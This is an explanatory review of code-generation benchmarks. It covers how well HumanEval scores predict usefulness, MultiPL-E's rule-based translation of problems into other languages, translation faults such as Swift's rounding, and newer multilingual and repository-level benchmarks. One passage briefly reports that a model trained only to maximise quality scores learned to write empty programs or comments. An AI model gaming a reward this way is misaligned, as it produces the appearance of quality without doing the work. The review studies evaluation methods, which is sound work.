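Programmers spend much of their time reading and changing existing code, so a working program that is hard to understand slows later work. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) shows that pass@1 on HumanEval does not reflect this difficulty. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to generate solutions to all 164 problems in six set-ups. The simplest called the model once, and the others added various combinations of an analyst that plans, a tester that criticises the code and a debugger that runs it.

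The set-ups fell into two groups, and one group produced code that was 50% to 130% more complex than the other's, on measures that include its length and the number of paths through it. The same groups appeared with both models, and also when Ashrafi counted only passing solutions. The more complex code did not score higher on pass@1, but a developer choosing by that score alone would have had no reason to prefer the simpler programs.

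Complexity measures only approximate how hard code is to maintain. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which these measures added little information once the researchers accounted for code length. Longer code takes more time to read, but short code can also be hard to understand.

Kadam therefore used several measures: warnings from an analyser, a complexity score, and ratings by language models and by people. With one call per problem, an instruction naming the desired quality increased maintainability warnings on all four models in the main test, by 4 to 7 per thousand lines. Returning the analyser's warnings to the model for correction removed more than 60% of them. But this did not make the code easier to maintain, since a language model rated the corrected code lower than code chosen from four ordinary completions.

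An automatic quality score added to HumanEval could have the same problem. In one study in Kadam's review, almost empty output received a perfect maintainability score. In another, a model trained only to maximise quality scores learned to write empty programs or comments. A quality score is useful only if the program must also pass tests.

Benchmarks made of short, finished functions cannot measure how code deteriorates as people add to it. In SlopCodeBench, agents repeatedly extend their own programs to meet new requirements. The code's structure deteriorated in 77% of the runs, and the best agent in the original study passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints. Instructions to write clean code improved the initial quality but did not slow the deterioration.

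### Whether HumanEval scores predict usefulness

A narrow test can still track a general ability. A model that writes short functions well may also be good at larger tasks, because both require understanding instructions and reasoning about code. Consistent with this, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes how coding assistants grew from autocomplete tools into agents that work on whole projects while HumanEval scores rose to saturation. But many things improved over those years, so the shared trend does not show that HumanEval can identify the more useful of two current models.

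*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with higher benchmark scores help programmers more. More than 200 programmers worked on coding tasks in a web-based editor, with help from language models of different strengths through autocomplete or chat. Models with higher scores made participants more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the differences in score. Participants' preferences, such as how often they accepted a suggestion, did not match how much a model helped.

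That last result seems to contradict GitHub Copilot research that Peng and colleagues cite as showing that acceptance rates predict productivity better than correctness does. But the Copilot research asked developers how productive they felt, whereas Mozannar and colleagues measured developers' performance, and people can like a tool that does little for their speed. The models in Mozannar and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, when HumanEval still separated models well, so the findings may not apply to models that all score above 90%.

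ProxyWar offers later evidence, though it uses its own unit tests instead of HumanEval's. Eighteen models wrote programs for nine games and puzzles, including Connect Four and poker. Programs that passed tests of the rules and the required interface then competed in tournaments. Peng and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.23 between the share of tests that a model's first attempts passed and its competitive rank. They conclude that measures such as pass@k do not predict performance in competition.

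Peng and colleagues' published results suggest a stronger relationship between pass rate and game performance. The rank correlation between the models' pass rates and their average ranks over the nine games is about 0.6. Peng and colleagues may have combined the games differently, but one of their main examples is also doubtful. They describe o3-mini as a middling competitor, but it had the highest pass rate and won the second-largest share of its matches. DeepSeek-R1 is a better example because it won the largest share even though three-quarters of the models passed more of the tests.

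Kadam's data give the best support for the argument that narrow tests can track broader qualities. Across the thirteen models, the share of new contest problems solved had a correlation of 0.97 with BaxBench scores and −0.96 with the number of maintainability warnings. Contest problems are narrow too, so a narrow test can do this if it is hard and new. However, these correlations partly reflect large differences between groups of models. The closed models solved 67% to 70% of the contest problems, while the three weakest open models solved 22% to 28%. Any two measures that separate such groups will correlate strongly, even if neither can rank similar models.

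HumanEval+ itself does less well. Kadam ran it on four of the models, calling each model once per problem. The last column shows maintainability warnings per thousand lines, so lower is better.

| Model | HumanEval+ | New contest problems | DeepSWE | BaxBench, working and secure | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 69.8% | 75.2% | 58.5% | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 27.7% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 26.5 |
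| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 23.0% | 10.2% | 30.2% | 28.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% | 26.4% | 29.2 |

The four models rank in the same order on HumanEval+ as in every other column except DeepSWE. With only four models, some of this agreement could be luck, and the three weaker models score so close together on the contest problems that their order there could change by chance.

The gaps between models on HumanEval+ do not match the gaps on the other two benchmarks. The first two models nearly tie on HumanEval+, but they are far apart on DeepSWE and 42 points apart on the contest problems. Gemma 4 31B leads gpt-oss-120b by almost 15 points on HumanEval+, but by only six on the contest problems, and it is slightly behind on DeepSWE. Their HumanEval+ scores could mislead someone choosing between those two for work on a real project.

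## How MultiPL-E translates the problems into other languages

HumanEval tests only Python. To find out whether a model writes Java or Rust equally well, an evaluator needs the same problems in each language, and rewriting 164 problems by hand in 18 languages would take 2,952 translations. Cassano and colleagues automated this with MultiPL-E, which contains 18 small programs that each translate Python benchmarks into one other language.

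Translating whole programs automatically is difficult because the translator has to reproduce everything the original language can do. MultiPL-E avoids most of this difficulty by translating only the function signature with its types, the unit tests, and the description with its examples. It does not need to translate the function body, which the model writes, or the reference solution, which the harness never runs. Cassano and colleagues point out that none of the translated parts contains arbitrary Python code. A unit test, for example, almost always calls the function on fixed values and compares the result with another fixed value.

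Cassano and colleagues call the translators compilers. Each compiler follows fixed rules and does not use a language model, so it always translates a given Python problem the same way. A typical compiler has about 200 lines of code, and the 18 range from 38 to 479 lines.

### One problem in Perl and C++

Problem 12 is to write a function that returns the longest string in a list. It should return the first if several strings tie, or `None` if the list is empty. One test checks that the function returns `None` for an empty list, and another checks that it returns `'x'` for `['x', 'y', 'z']`.

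The table shows the main parts of this problem in Perl and C++. Perl is dynamically typed, so a programmer does not have to declare what type of data a function takes or returns. C++ is statically typed, so the programmer has to declare these types, and a program that does not match the declared types does not compile.

| Part | Python | Perl | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | `strings: List[str]` | `my($strings) = @_;` | `std::vector<std::string> strings` |
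| Type of result | `Optional[str]` | (not declared) | `std::optional<std::string>` |
| Empty list | `[]` | `[]` | `std::vector<std::string>()` |
| Missing value | `None` | `undef` | `std::nullopt` |
| Comparison | `==` | `eq_deeply` | `==` |

A MultiPL-E compiler translates values recursively. For a list, it translates each item, including any nested lists, and puts the results between the new language's brackets. Each kind of value needs only a short rule. The Perl rule for dictionaries, which Cassano and colleagues print in their instructions for adding a language, is one line that joins each key to its value with `=>`. It turns `{"a": 2}` into `{"a" => 2}`.

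In Python, `==` compares the contents of two lists. In Perl, it only checks whether two references point to the same list in memory, so a function that returned a correct new list would fail a test that used `==`. MultiPL-E's Perl tests therefore use `eq_deeply`, which compares nested data item by item. In C++, `==` already compares the contents of vectors, the C++ equivalent of lists.

MultiPL-E's Perl compiler can ignore types, but its C++ compiler needs one for every argument and result. Only the first 30 HumanEval problems have annotations for both their arguments and their results, so Cassano and colleagues had to add the missing types. The C++ compiler converts the innermost type in each annotation first, so `str` becomes `std::string` and `List[str]` becomes a vector of `std::string`.

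Types also affect how the compiler writes values. An empty list in Python is just `[]`, but an empty vector in C++ needs an element type. The Python list has no elements to infer that type from, so the compiler has to get it from the function signature.

Some Python functions return different types in different cases. Problem 103 returns a string of binary digits, or the number −1 if the input is invalid. The C++ prompt begins by defining a new type that can hold either a string or an integer, as the copy in Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets* shows. The model then has to return a value of this type, which exists only in this prompt, so the task is a little different from the Python original.

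In Rust, a result that may be missing has the type `Option`, and a result `n` that is present is written as `Some(n)`. An expected result of 5 in a Python test therefore becomes `Some(5)` in Rust, but only if the function's declared return type is optional. C++ can compare an optional string directly with an ordinary one, so the expected `"x"` in problem 12 needs no wrapper.

Problem 136, which asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, returns a pair of optional values. The C++ compiler wraps each half separately. In Bud Ecosystem's copy, the Python result `(None, 1)` becomes:

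```cpp
std::make_tuple(std::optional<long>(std::nullopt),
                std::optional<long>(1))
```

**Descriptions.** The compiler moves the docstring into comments, which start with `#` in Perl and `//` in C++. It rewrites the doctests with the same rules it uses for the unit tests. It also replaces some of Python's vocabulary, so "list" becomes "vector" in C++ and `True` becomes `1` in Perl. It takes these replacements from a table with one row per language and leaves the rest of the English unchanged. Replacing text mechanically can introduce errors. In a copy of the Rust problems on blob42.xyz, one description refers to a "rsthon function", presumably because the software replaced the "py" in "python" with "rs", the abbreviation for Rust.

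### Assembling and running the program

The harness joins the translated prompt, the model's completion and the translated tests into one file. For problem 12 in C++, the result looks roughly like this, with a shorter description, one simplified test instead of the full set, and no lines that load libraries:

```cpp
// Return the longest string in the vector.
// >>> longest({"a", "bb", "ccc"})
// "ccc"
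std::optional<std::string> longest(std::vector<std::string> strings) {
    // the model's completion goes here
}
int main() {
    assert(longest({"x", "y", "z"}) == "x");
}
```

The stop sequence for C++ is a line break followed directly by a closing brace, which normally marks the end of a function. The harness cuts the completion just before this sequence, so the test code starts with a brace to close the function.

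This rule is stricter than the one for Python, which keeps nested helper functions. C++ does not allow ordinary functions inside other functions, and the harness removes anything after the main function. The model can still define an unnamed function inside the body, but a programmer would often write a separate helper instead.

Each language also needs an execution script. The Perl script runs the `perl` program on the file. Cassano and colleagues recommend recording at least four outcomes: success, timeout, syntax error and exception (an error that stops a running program). Some scripts for typed languages also separate compilation errors from runtime errors. Only success counts towards pass@k, but the other outcomes help an evaluator distinguish mistakes in interpreting the problem from mistakes in the language's syntax.

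Installing the tools for so many languages takes a lot of work, so MultiPL-E provides a container with all of them. The recommended command runs the container without network access, which gives more protection than OpenAI's public script for HumanEval.

### What the compilers cannot translate

MultiPL-E can translate a test only if it checks that two first-order values are equal. First-order values are plain data, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, as opposed to functions. The tests therefore cannot pass a function as an argument, check that a program raises a particular error, or examine a file the program has written. The prompt also can't contain code before the function signature, except imports of type names.

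HumanEval mostly fits these rules because OpenAI wrote simple functions with simple tests. Cassano and colleagues dropped three of the 164 problems and changed two others. One kind of obstacle is ordinary Python code in the prompt, which a translator would have to translate. The prompt for the rotated-string problem, for example, contains the Python function that rotates the letters, and the task is to write a function that reverses the rotation.

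That leaves 161 problems. In some typed languages, up to five of these could not be translated in the original version because their types had no equivalent. The numbers have since changed slightly. In a later copy of the dataset, Cassano and colleagues list these totals:

| Languages | HumanEval problems | MBPP problems |
|---|---|---|
| C++, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby | 161 | 397 |
| Java, C# | 158 | 386 |
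| Rust | 156 | 354 |
| Go | 154 | 374 |

Missing problems can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model solves 120 of the 161 problems in C++, or 74.5%, and would solve the same ones in Go. If the seven problems missing from Go are all ones it fails, its Go score is 120 out of 154, or 77.9%. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the two languages only on the problems they share.

Cassano and colleagues left out C and SQL. C has no standard type for a dictionary or for a list that stores its own length, so these Python values have no single natural equivalent in C. SQL is designed to query database tables, which most HumanEval problems don't involve.

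The translated tests also have the same weaknesses as the originals. If no test for a Python problem includes a negative number, the tests for its 18 translations don't either. EvalPlus, which adds tests to HumanEval, could reduce this problem because the inputs it generates are mostly plain data. But someone would have to translate the larger set of tests and check it in every language.

### Codex, CodeGen and InCoder in 19 languages

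In 2022, Cassano and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 (a later version of Codex), Salesforce's CodeGen and Meta's InCoder. They generated 200 completions per problem. With 161 problems in each of 19 languages, including Python, that is about 600,000 completions per model for HumanEval alone.

Codex was the strongest of the three models. It solved 45.9% of the Python problems with one completion and slightly more of the JavaScript ones. This difference was not statistically significant, so JavaScript, Python, C++, Scala and TypeScript are better described as tied, although Cassano and colleagues summarise Codex as best on JavaScript and equally good on the other four. Even generating 200 completions per problem cannot settle such a close comparison, because the choice of the 161 problems alone can contribute a standard error of up to 3.9 points.

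The tie between Python and JavaScript is still informative, because the original Codex was trained mainly for Python and HumanEval is a Python benchmark, so a large Python advantage would not have been surprising. Much of the work in a HumanEval problem is deciding what the function should do, which is the same in every language, so a model that can find the right steps needs only modest ability in JavaScript to write them down.

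Codex generally did better in widely used languages than in rare ones, as one would expect if a model's skill in a language depends on how much code it has seen in that language. But Cassano and colleagues found that Codex did as well in some niche languages as in more popular ones. Popularity is an imperfect measure of training data, and OpenAI did not publish how much code in each language code-davinci-002 had seen. A rare language may also be easier for a model if it resembles a common one.

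Static typing could plausibly help or hurt a model's performance. A signature such as `std::optional<std::string>` shows that the function may return nothing, whereas with an untyped signature the model has to rely on the description for this. But a program in a typed language can also fail because of a type error on a line that the tests would never have run. Cassano and colleagues found no overall effect of static typing. The two influences may cancel out, but 19 languages are also too few to separate typing from the languages' other differences.

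The MultiPL-E paper also examines gradually typed languages, in which type annotations are optional. These allow a better test of how annotations affect scores, because the language stays the same and only the annotations change. Here too, the annotations had little effect. For problems this simple, the description and examples probably make most of the types obvious.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, on average. Cassano and colleagues found that it did not correlate strongly with the correctness of the generated code, although it is easy to compare across languages because it requires only some sample code in each and no tests.

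This is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found when they selected completions by average log probability, which is nearly the same quantity as perplexity. It was only a weak guide to correctness. Perplexity cannot replace running the code when comparing languages.

### How much the form of the prompt matters

Writing a compiler requires some judgment calls, such as which comment style to use. Cassano and colleagues made these choices based on their own knowledge of each language or its community's style guides. Some of the choices considerably affected the scores.

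The largest difference was in Perl, where including argument names raised the score by about 8 points. A Perl function receives all its arguments in a single unnamed array, so its first line does not have to list them. MultiPL-E adds a line that names each argument, such as `my($strings) = @_;` in problem 12. In PHP and Racket, which both have more than one way of writing comments, the comment style changed the score by 3.1 and 1.9 points, respectively.

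These effects limit what comparisons between languages can show. If Perl had kept its original prompt, a reader might have concluded that Codex was 8 points worse at Perl than it was. A difference of two or three points between PHP and another language could also come from the comments. Comparisons between models in one language are safer because every model receives the same prompt. Even so, some models may be more sensitive than others to the prompt's form.

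Cassano and colleagues also made an ablation, a comparison in which researchers remove or change one part at a time. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MultiPL-E* describes three variants of the fully translated prompt:

- The description is completely unchanged, including Python's terms and any Python doctests.
- The doctests are in the new language, but the rest of the description keeps Python's terms.
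- The prompt has no doctests.

Comparing the first two variants isolates the effect of translating the examples, and comparing the second with the full translation isolates that of using terms such as "vector". MBPP has no doctests, so only its terminology can vary.

The current dataset no longer includes these variants, but older revisions and copies still do. The C++ problems in Bud Ecosystem's collection use the unchanged variant. Their prompts contain "list" instead of "vector" and give examples in Python above a C++ signature. Two evaluations can therefore both report a "MultiPL-E C++" score despite using different prompts.

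### Adoption and new languages

BigCode, an open research project that develops language models for code, was an important early user of MultiPL-E. According to Cassano and colleagues, BigCode evaluated its SantaCoder model with version 0.2.0 of the benchmark and SantaCoder's larger successor, StarCoder, with version 0.3.0. The project also included MultiPL-E in its evaluation software and in a public leaderboard of multilingual code models, which made it easy for other developers to report scores on the same benchmark.

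Scores from different versions of MultiPL-E are not always comparable. Version 0.3.0 corrected prompts and tests for several typed languages, which raised the HumanEval results for Java by about 2%. A later update removed a faulty stop sequence that could have lowered every result for Lua. Other researchers have found further defects in the translations.

The system has also grown. To add a language, a programmer has to write a compiler, an execution script and a row in the table of terms. The existing benchmarks can then be translated into that language without further work on individual problems. Adding a benchmark is even easier, since it requires only a folder of Python files in the right format, which all the existing compilers can translate.

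The published dataset covers Clojure, Dart, Elixir, Haskell and OCaml as well as the original 18 languages, and its Hugging Face card also lists Ada as supported. Outside contributors added Dart and Ada. MultiPL-E also has compilers for MATLAB, Luau and three languages designed for mathematical proofs about programs (Lean, Coq and Dafny), but Cassano and colleagues left these languages out of the dataset when they released version 3.0.

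MultiPL-E has the same problems in every language, so researchers can use it for more than comparing scores. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) uses it to measure how reliably a model translates programs from each language into each other language. The paper's system combines these results with the model's scores on MBPP in 17 languages. For each target language, it selects three intermediate languages in which the model is likely to find a solution and from which it is likely to translate that solution correctly. This could help a programmer who needs code in a language the model handles poorly.

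### Scores by language since 2024

Like HumanEval, MultiPL-E is now used mainly to test small models and base models. The table shows pass@1 for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, both from 2024, and Seed-Coder, from 2025. All three are base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Language | StarCoder2-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Seed-Coder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 35.4% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
| JavaScript | 36.0% | 60.3% | 77.6% |
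| TypeScript | 34.0% | 64.2% | 77.4% |
| Java | 38.0% | 53.2% | 72.8% |
| C++ | 40.4% | 62.1% | 69.6% |
| PHP | 30.4% | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| C# | 46.2% | 60.8% | 53.8% |
| Bash | 13.9% | 38.6% | 48.1% |

Seed-Coder scores almost the same in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, the same pattern that Cassano and colleagues found for Codex. Qwen2.5-Coder scores clearly higher in Python, but part of that gap may come from the prompt rather than the model's knowledge of Python. Its Python run used a chat template, the formatting that chat models expect, which raised the score considerably, and the runs in the other languages may not have used one.

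Bash has the lowest score in every column. It is a language for controlling a computer from the command line, and its functions mostly exchange text, so the compiler has to represent a list as a string with spaces between the items. The prompt has to explain this to the model. A low score may therefore mean that HumanEval's problems suit Bash badly, and it does not show that a model is equally bad at the tasks people normally use Bash for.

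The C# scores are harder to explain. C# is widely used and resembles Java, yet Seed-Coder scored 19 points lower in C# than in Java, while StarCoder2 had its best score in C#. Different amounts of C# in the training data could produce this pattern, and so could formatting differences that the harness handles badly. Qwen2.5-Coder's Java scores are also odd. The 14-billion-parameter version beat the 7-billion version in the other seven languages but scored only 46.8% in Java, solving ten fewer problems than the smaller model. An evaluator would have to read the failed completions to find out why.

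### Uses in 2026

Developers still use MultiPL-E to compare training data. *UltraData-Code* (2026) gave models a further 10 billion tokens of training on different collections of code, then tested them on the HumanEval and MBPP problems in ten languages other than Python. With seven of the collections, the average HumanEval score ranged from 7.8% to 18.2%. These scores are far from saturation, so the benchmark can still distinguish models at this level.

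The results for a single language are less reliable. In Rust, four of the collections led to scores between 3.2% and 12.8%, or 5 and 20 of the 156 problems. Two of the four scored 9.6%, only five problems behind the best. Averaging over ten languages makes the comparison more reliable, but it helps less than ten separate benchmarks would. Every language has the same problems, so a collection that happens to contain code resembling several of them can gain an advantage in all ten languages.

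Leading models already solve nearly all of the Python originals, so the translated problems are presumably too easy for them in most popular languages. Translations into a rare language might still reveal differences between these models. Cassano and colleagues now direct users who want harder multilingual problems to Ag-LiveCodeBench-X.

*Multi-LCB* (2026) extends LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, to 12 languages. It averages each model's results over ten runs. Most models scored below 40% on problems published between February and May 2025, and scores differed substantially between languages. Even large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better in Python than in other languages, though by a smaller margin. The paper concludes that a strong result in Python does not reliably predict strong results in other languages.

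This can be consistent with the near-ties on MultiPL-E because the tasks differ in length and complexity. A HumanEval solution may need only a loop and a few conditions, which look similar in most languages. A contest solution is longer, so a model has more chances to make a mistake in an unfamiliar language. *Multi-LCB* also suggests that developers use mostly Python when they train models to reason about code. A model trained this way could learn to solve hard problems in Python without becoming equally good at solving them in Rust, and HumanEval's problems would be too simple to reveal the difference.

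## Where translated problems go wrong

A model may score lower in Swift than in Python because of errors in the translated problems rather than a weakness in the model. Some translated problems are wrong or impossible to solve in the new language, for instance because a test checks for an answer that only Python gives. Others are translated correctly but are still tasks that a Python programmer would set, so a good score on them does not show that a model can use the features particular to Swift.

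### Faults in the Swift and Kotlin versions

*SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) examined the Swift versions of existing benchmarks and found eight HumanEval problems in MultiPL-E that no model solved even once. One cause was a prompt that names an argument `operator`, a reserved word in Swift. Another was that Python's `round` takes a number exactly halfway between two integers to the even one, while Swift's takes it to the one farther from zero.

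| Exact value | Python | Swift |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8.5 | 8 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10.5 | 10 | 11 |

The Swift tests keep the expected values from the Python tests. If the exact result is 8.5, a function that calls Swift's `round` returns 9, but the test requires 8. The function could pass by explicitly using banker's rounding, but the description asks only for the nearest integer. The problem is presumably number 103, which asks for the average of a range of integers, rounded and converted to binary. One of its examples gives 26 for the range from 20 to 33, whose average is 26.5, so a model could infer the rounding rule, though this detail is easy to miss.

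Eight problems are about 5% of the set, so if all eight are impossible, a perfect model would score only 95% in Swift. Every model loses the same points, so their ranking in Swift stays the same, but each model's gap between Python and Swift can be overstated by up to five points.

Petrukha and colleagues found serious problems with tuples in 10% of MultiPL-E's Swift version of MBPP. One task is to turn an array of integers into a tuple. This works in Python, where a tuple can have any length, but it is impossible in Swift because a tuple's length is part of its type, and a function has to declare its return type before the array's length is known.

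They also examined HumanEval-XL, another multilingual version of HumanEval. In 27% of its Swift problems, an argument has the type `AnyHashable`, which can hold almost any value but hides its type. A function that receives numbers this way must convert them before adding them. Some problems also require the text "none" where a Swift programmer would return `nil`, which represents a missing value.

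Petrukha and colleagues describe these benchmarks as translated by language models, but MultiPL-E uses fixed rules, which makes its mistakes easier to repair. A language model may make a different mistake in each problem, whereas a faulty rule repeats the same mistake, so one correction fixes every affected problem. A rule for translating values would not catch the rounding fault, though, because the 8 in the Python test correctly becomes an 8 in Swift. To find that fault, someone has to know that the two languages' rounding functions have the same name but behave differently.

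In *Kotlin ML Pack*, Titov, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) report similar trouble with the Kotlin problems in MBXP, a collection of translated benchmarks introduced in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022). Many signatures used the type `Any`, and Kotlin's built-in sort method cannot sort an array of `Any`. Cassano and colleagues had also criticised MBXP for such types.

A Kotlin test for HumanEval problem 2, which asks for the part of a number after the decimal point, was too strict. The obvious solution, `number - Math.floor(number)`, failed because its result was off by less than a hundred-millionth. Titov and colleagues had a competitive programmer with six years of Kotlin experience rewrite all the solutions and tests, and a second programmer reviewed them.

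### SwiftEval's native problems

Even if every fault were corrected, the translated problems would still be Python exercises written in Swift. Petrukha and colleagues therefore had an experienced Swift engineer write 28 new problems, which make up SwiftEval. These problems use features such as protocols (lists of functions that a type must provide), enumerations and closures. The tasks include comparing version numbers, running a system program and building a cache with a maximum capacity. Each has three to five unit tests, and some require a class instead of a function.

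The researchers ran 44 models from 2024 or earlier, with 20 completions per problem. The table shows pass@1 for seven of them.

| Model | HumanEval, Python | SwiftEval, Swift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B Instruct | 92.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B Instruct | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat | 83.5% | 37.9% |
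| Yi-Coder 1.5B Chat | 67.7% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B score almost equally on HumanEval but are 49 points apart on SwiftEval. The published 95% intervals are only about ±4 points, but they appear to treat all 560 completions per model as independent. With only 28 problems, the choice of problems could shift a score of 40% by as much as 18 points either way. That can't explain the 49-point gap, but it could easily account for GPT-4o's drop of 1.4 points.

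The large drops are harder to explain because the language changed from Python to Swift between the two columns, and the tasks changed from short exercises to practical problems that are often longer. The harness probably changed too, since most of the HumanEval scores look like results from one completion per problem. A model could do badly on SwiftEval because it is weak at Swift or because it cannot design a cache in any language. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need a corrected Swift translation of HumanEval or the SwiftEval tasks adapted to Python.

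Of the 14,671 completions that failed, 12,518 did not compile, so each of those had at least one mistake in Swift itself. Weak knowledge of the language must therefore explain a good part of the drops. But some of these programs would presumably have failed the tests even if they had compiled, and a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake that stops compilation.

Petrukha and colleagues also suggest that small models had memorised HumanEval. Among models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, size correlated at 0.30 with the HumanEval score and at 0.50 with the SwiftEval score. Memorising the answers would let small models score nearly as well as large ones on HumanEval, but size would matter more on new problems.

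This is weak evidence. The correlations are based on only 37 models, and a test that accounts for both correlations coming from the same models gives a p-value of about 0.18. Many of the models are also closely related, so they amount to fewer than 37 independent cases.

Even a real difference in scores could have more than one explanation. CodeQwen1.5's chat version scores 32 points higher on HumanEval than its base version but slightly lower on SwiftEval. The chat version may have memorised answers, or it may have been trained on many short Python exercises, which teaches a real but narrow skill. Searching the training data for the benchmark's problems is a more direct test for memorisation.

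### Other ways to cover many languages

Each way of building a multilingual benchmark introduces different faults. *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEval-X, for which people rewrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. *CRUXEval-X* (2024), which tests whether models understand code and can predict its behaviour, had language models translate its programs and then correct them using the error messages.

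| Benchmark | Translation | Solution in each language | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPL-E | Fixed rules | No | Python's rounding in Swift tests |
| MBXP | Automatic analysis of prompts and tests | Yes, generated | Types too general in Kotlin |
| HumanEval-X | By hand | Yes, written by people | Some wrong C++ solutions |
| CRUXEval-X | Language models | Yes, translated | Hard-to-translate problems left out |

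A solution that passes the tests proves that a problem is solvable. MultiPL-E has no such solutions in its target languages, so an impossible tuple problem can stay in the set unnoticed. The same applies to projects that reuse its rules, such as HumanEval-X++, which tests translating code into 25 languages and comes from *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026).

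But a problem that comes with a solution can still have poor tests. *MORepair* (2024) added stricter tests to the C++ part of HumanEval-X, and some of the benchmark's solutions failed them and had to be corrected. *CatCode* (2024) reports that three problems in the published Java version of MBXP's HumanEval had no tests.

In HumanEval-X, Zheng and colleagues solved the rounding problem by translating by hand and changing the expected results to match how each language rounds. They also removed the prefix `0b` from Java tests on binary numbers, because Python's conversion function adds it and Java's does not. Each language then has a fair test, although the correct answer to the "same" problem differs between languages. Translating by hand takes a lot of work, and HumanEval-X covers only five languages, far fewer than MultiPL-E.

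CRUXEval-X discarded problems that were difficult to translate. It first selected 563 problems with correct translations in at least 16 languages, then kept 500 of them. Problems that depend on a peculiarity of one language are the most likely to be lost. For example, Julia numbers the items in a list from 1, while Python starts at 0. The remaining problems allow a fairer comparison but test less of what makes the languages different.

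**Natural languages.** *HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) also varies the language of the description. It has 80 prompts for each combination of 23 natural languages and 12 programming languages, or 22,080 in total. An evaluator can therefore keep the code in Java and change only the description from English to another language. A difference in scores may then come from a poor translation, so for *mHumanEval*, Raihan and colleagues (2025) checked the quality of their machine translations into more than 200 languages and had experts translate the problems into 15.

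**Separate tasks for each language.** McEval covers many programming languages and tests code explanation and completion as well as generation. According to *Multi-LCB*, McEval uses a different set of tasks for each language. This lets the tasks suit the language, but a model could score lower in one language just because that language's tasks are harder.

**Object-oriented problems.** MultiOOP tests whether models can write classes in six languages. To build it, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) dropped 164 of the 431 problems in a Python benchmark and translated the rest (*A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*). Some of the dropped problems relied on features that other languages lack, such as inheriting from several classes, which Java and C# do not allow.

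MultiOOP has two scores. One counts programs that pass the tests, and the stricter one also requires the program to contain the requested names and constructs. Under the stricter score, GPT-4o mini's pass@1 falls from 58.9% to 48.1% in Python, but from 57.6% to 4.4% in PHP. The PHP drop is probably caused by the program that searches PHP code for the required names, because most of the other models that did reasonably well on the PHP tests also lost nearly all of their score. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often write working code without understanding object-oriented concepts, but it is hard to believe that so many models lack this understanding only in PHP.

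*Multi-LCB* avoids translating function signatures by having the model write a complete program that reads and prints text. For example, a program that computes a binomial coefficient reads `5 2` and prints `10` in any language. Because there are no types to translate, adding a language takes little more than a command to compile and run it. The tasks come from contest sites that accept many languages, so the task writers already avoid anything specific to one language. The developers inspected about 500 tasks and found no language-specific inconsistencies.

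The drawback is that every program has to parse its input and format its output exactly. A program with a correct algorithm fails if it misreads the input, and the score does not distinguish this from a wrong algorithm.

### From functions to repositories

Benchmarks can also take tasks from real software in each language. For *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 58 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++, removed parts of the code and asked models to write them again. The 2,590 tasks range from a single function to a whole file to an entire project. Before testing any model, the researchers confirmed that the original code passes every task. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more tests for projects whose tests left much of the code unchecked. The original Java tests ran only 31% of the lines on average.

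The table shows the share of tasks in which the best system at each level passed every test. The best system for functions was GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder, which searches the repository for relevant code. For files, it was GPT-5.4 with Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model). For repositories, it was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code, which received the file structure and interfaces in advance.

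| Language | Functions | Files | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 78.5% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Go | 72.2% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Java | 65.4% | 82.8% | 18.2% |
| JavaScript | 77.3% | 88.5% | 45.5% |
| Python | 42.1% | 61.5% | 30.8% |
| All | 71.7% | 76.7% | 31.0% |

Whole repositories are much harder than functions or files. Claude Code's success rate fell from 31.0% to 22.4% without the structure. Yang and colleagues did not test the coding agents on single functions, so the slightly higher figure for files than for functions does not mean that files are easier.

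C++ has the highest scores for functions and the lowest for repositories, where Claude Code solved none of the eleven. Python, usually a model's strongest language, has the lowest scores for both functions and files. The 252 Python functions come from a separate set of 13 repositories, which may be harder than the others or have stricter tests. A shortage of Python in the training data cannot explain the low scores.

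Of RepoCoder's functions that built successfully, 96% in C++ passed every test, compared with 56% in Python. A C++ compiler catches some mistakes that appear only in the tests in Python, but this changes when a wrong function fails, not how many functions are correct. Realistic tasks therefore don't allow the direct comparison between languages that was the main advantage of translating the same problems.

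### How to interpret a gap between two languages

A lower score in one language can come from the model's weaker skill in that language, a faulty translation, the form of the prompt, or tasks that suit the language badly. If the benchmark uses the same problems in both languages, an evaluator should first compare the results problem by problem to see whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.

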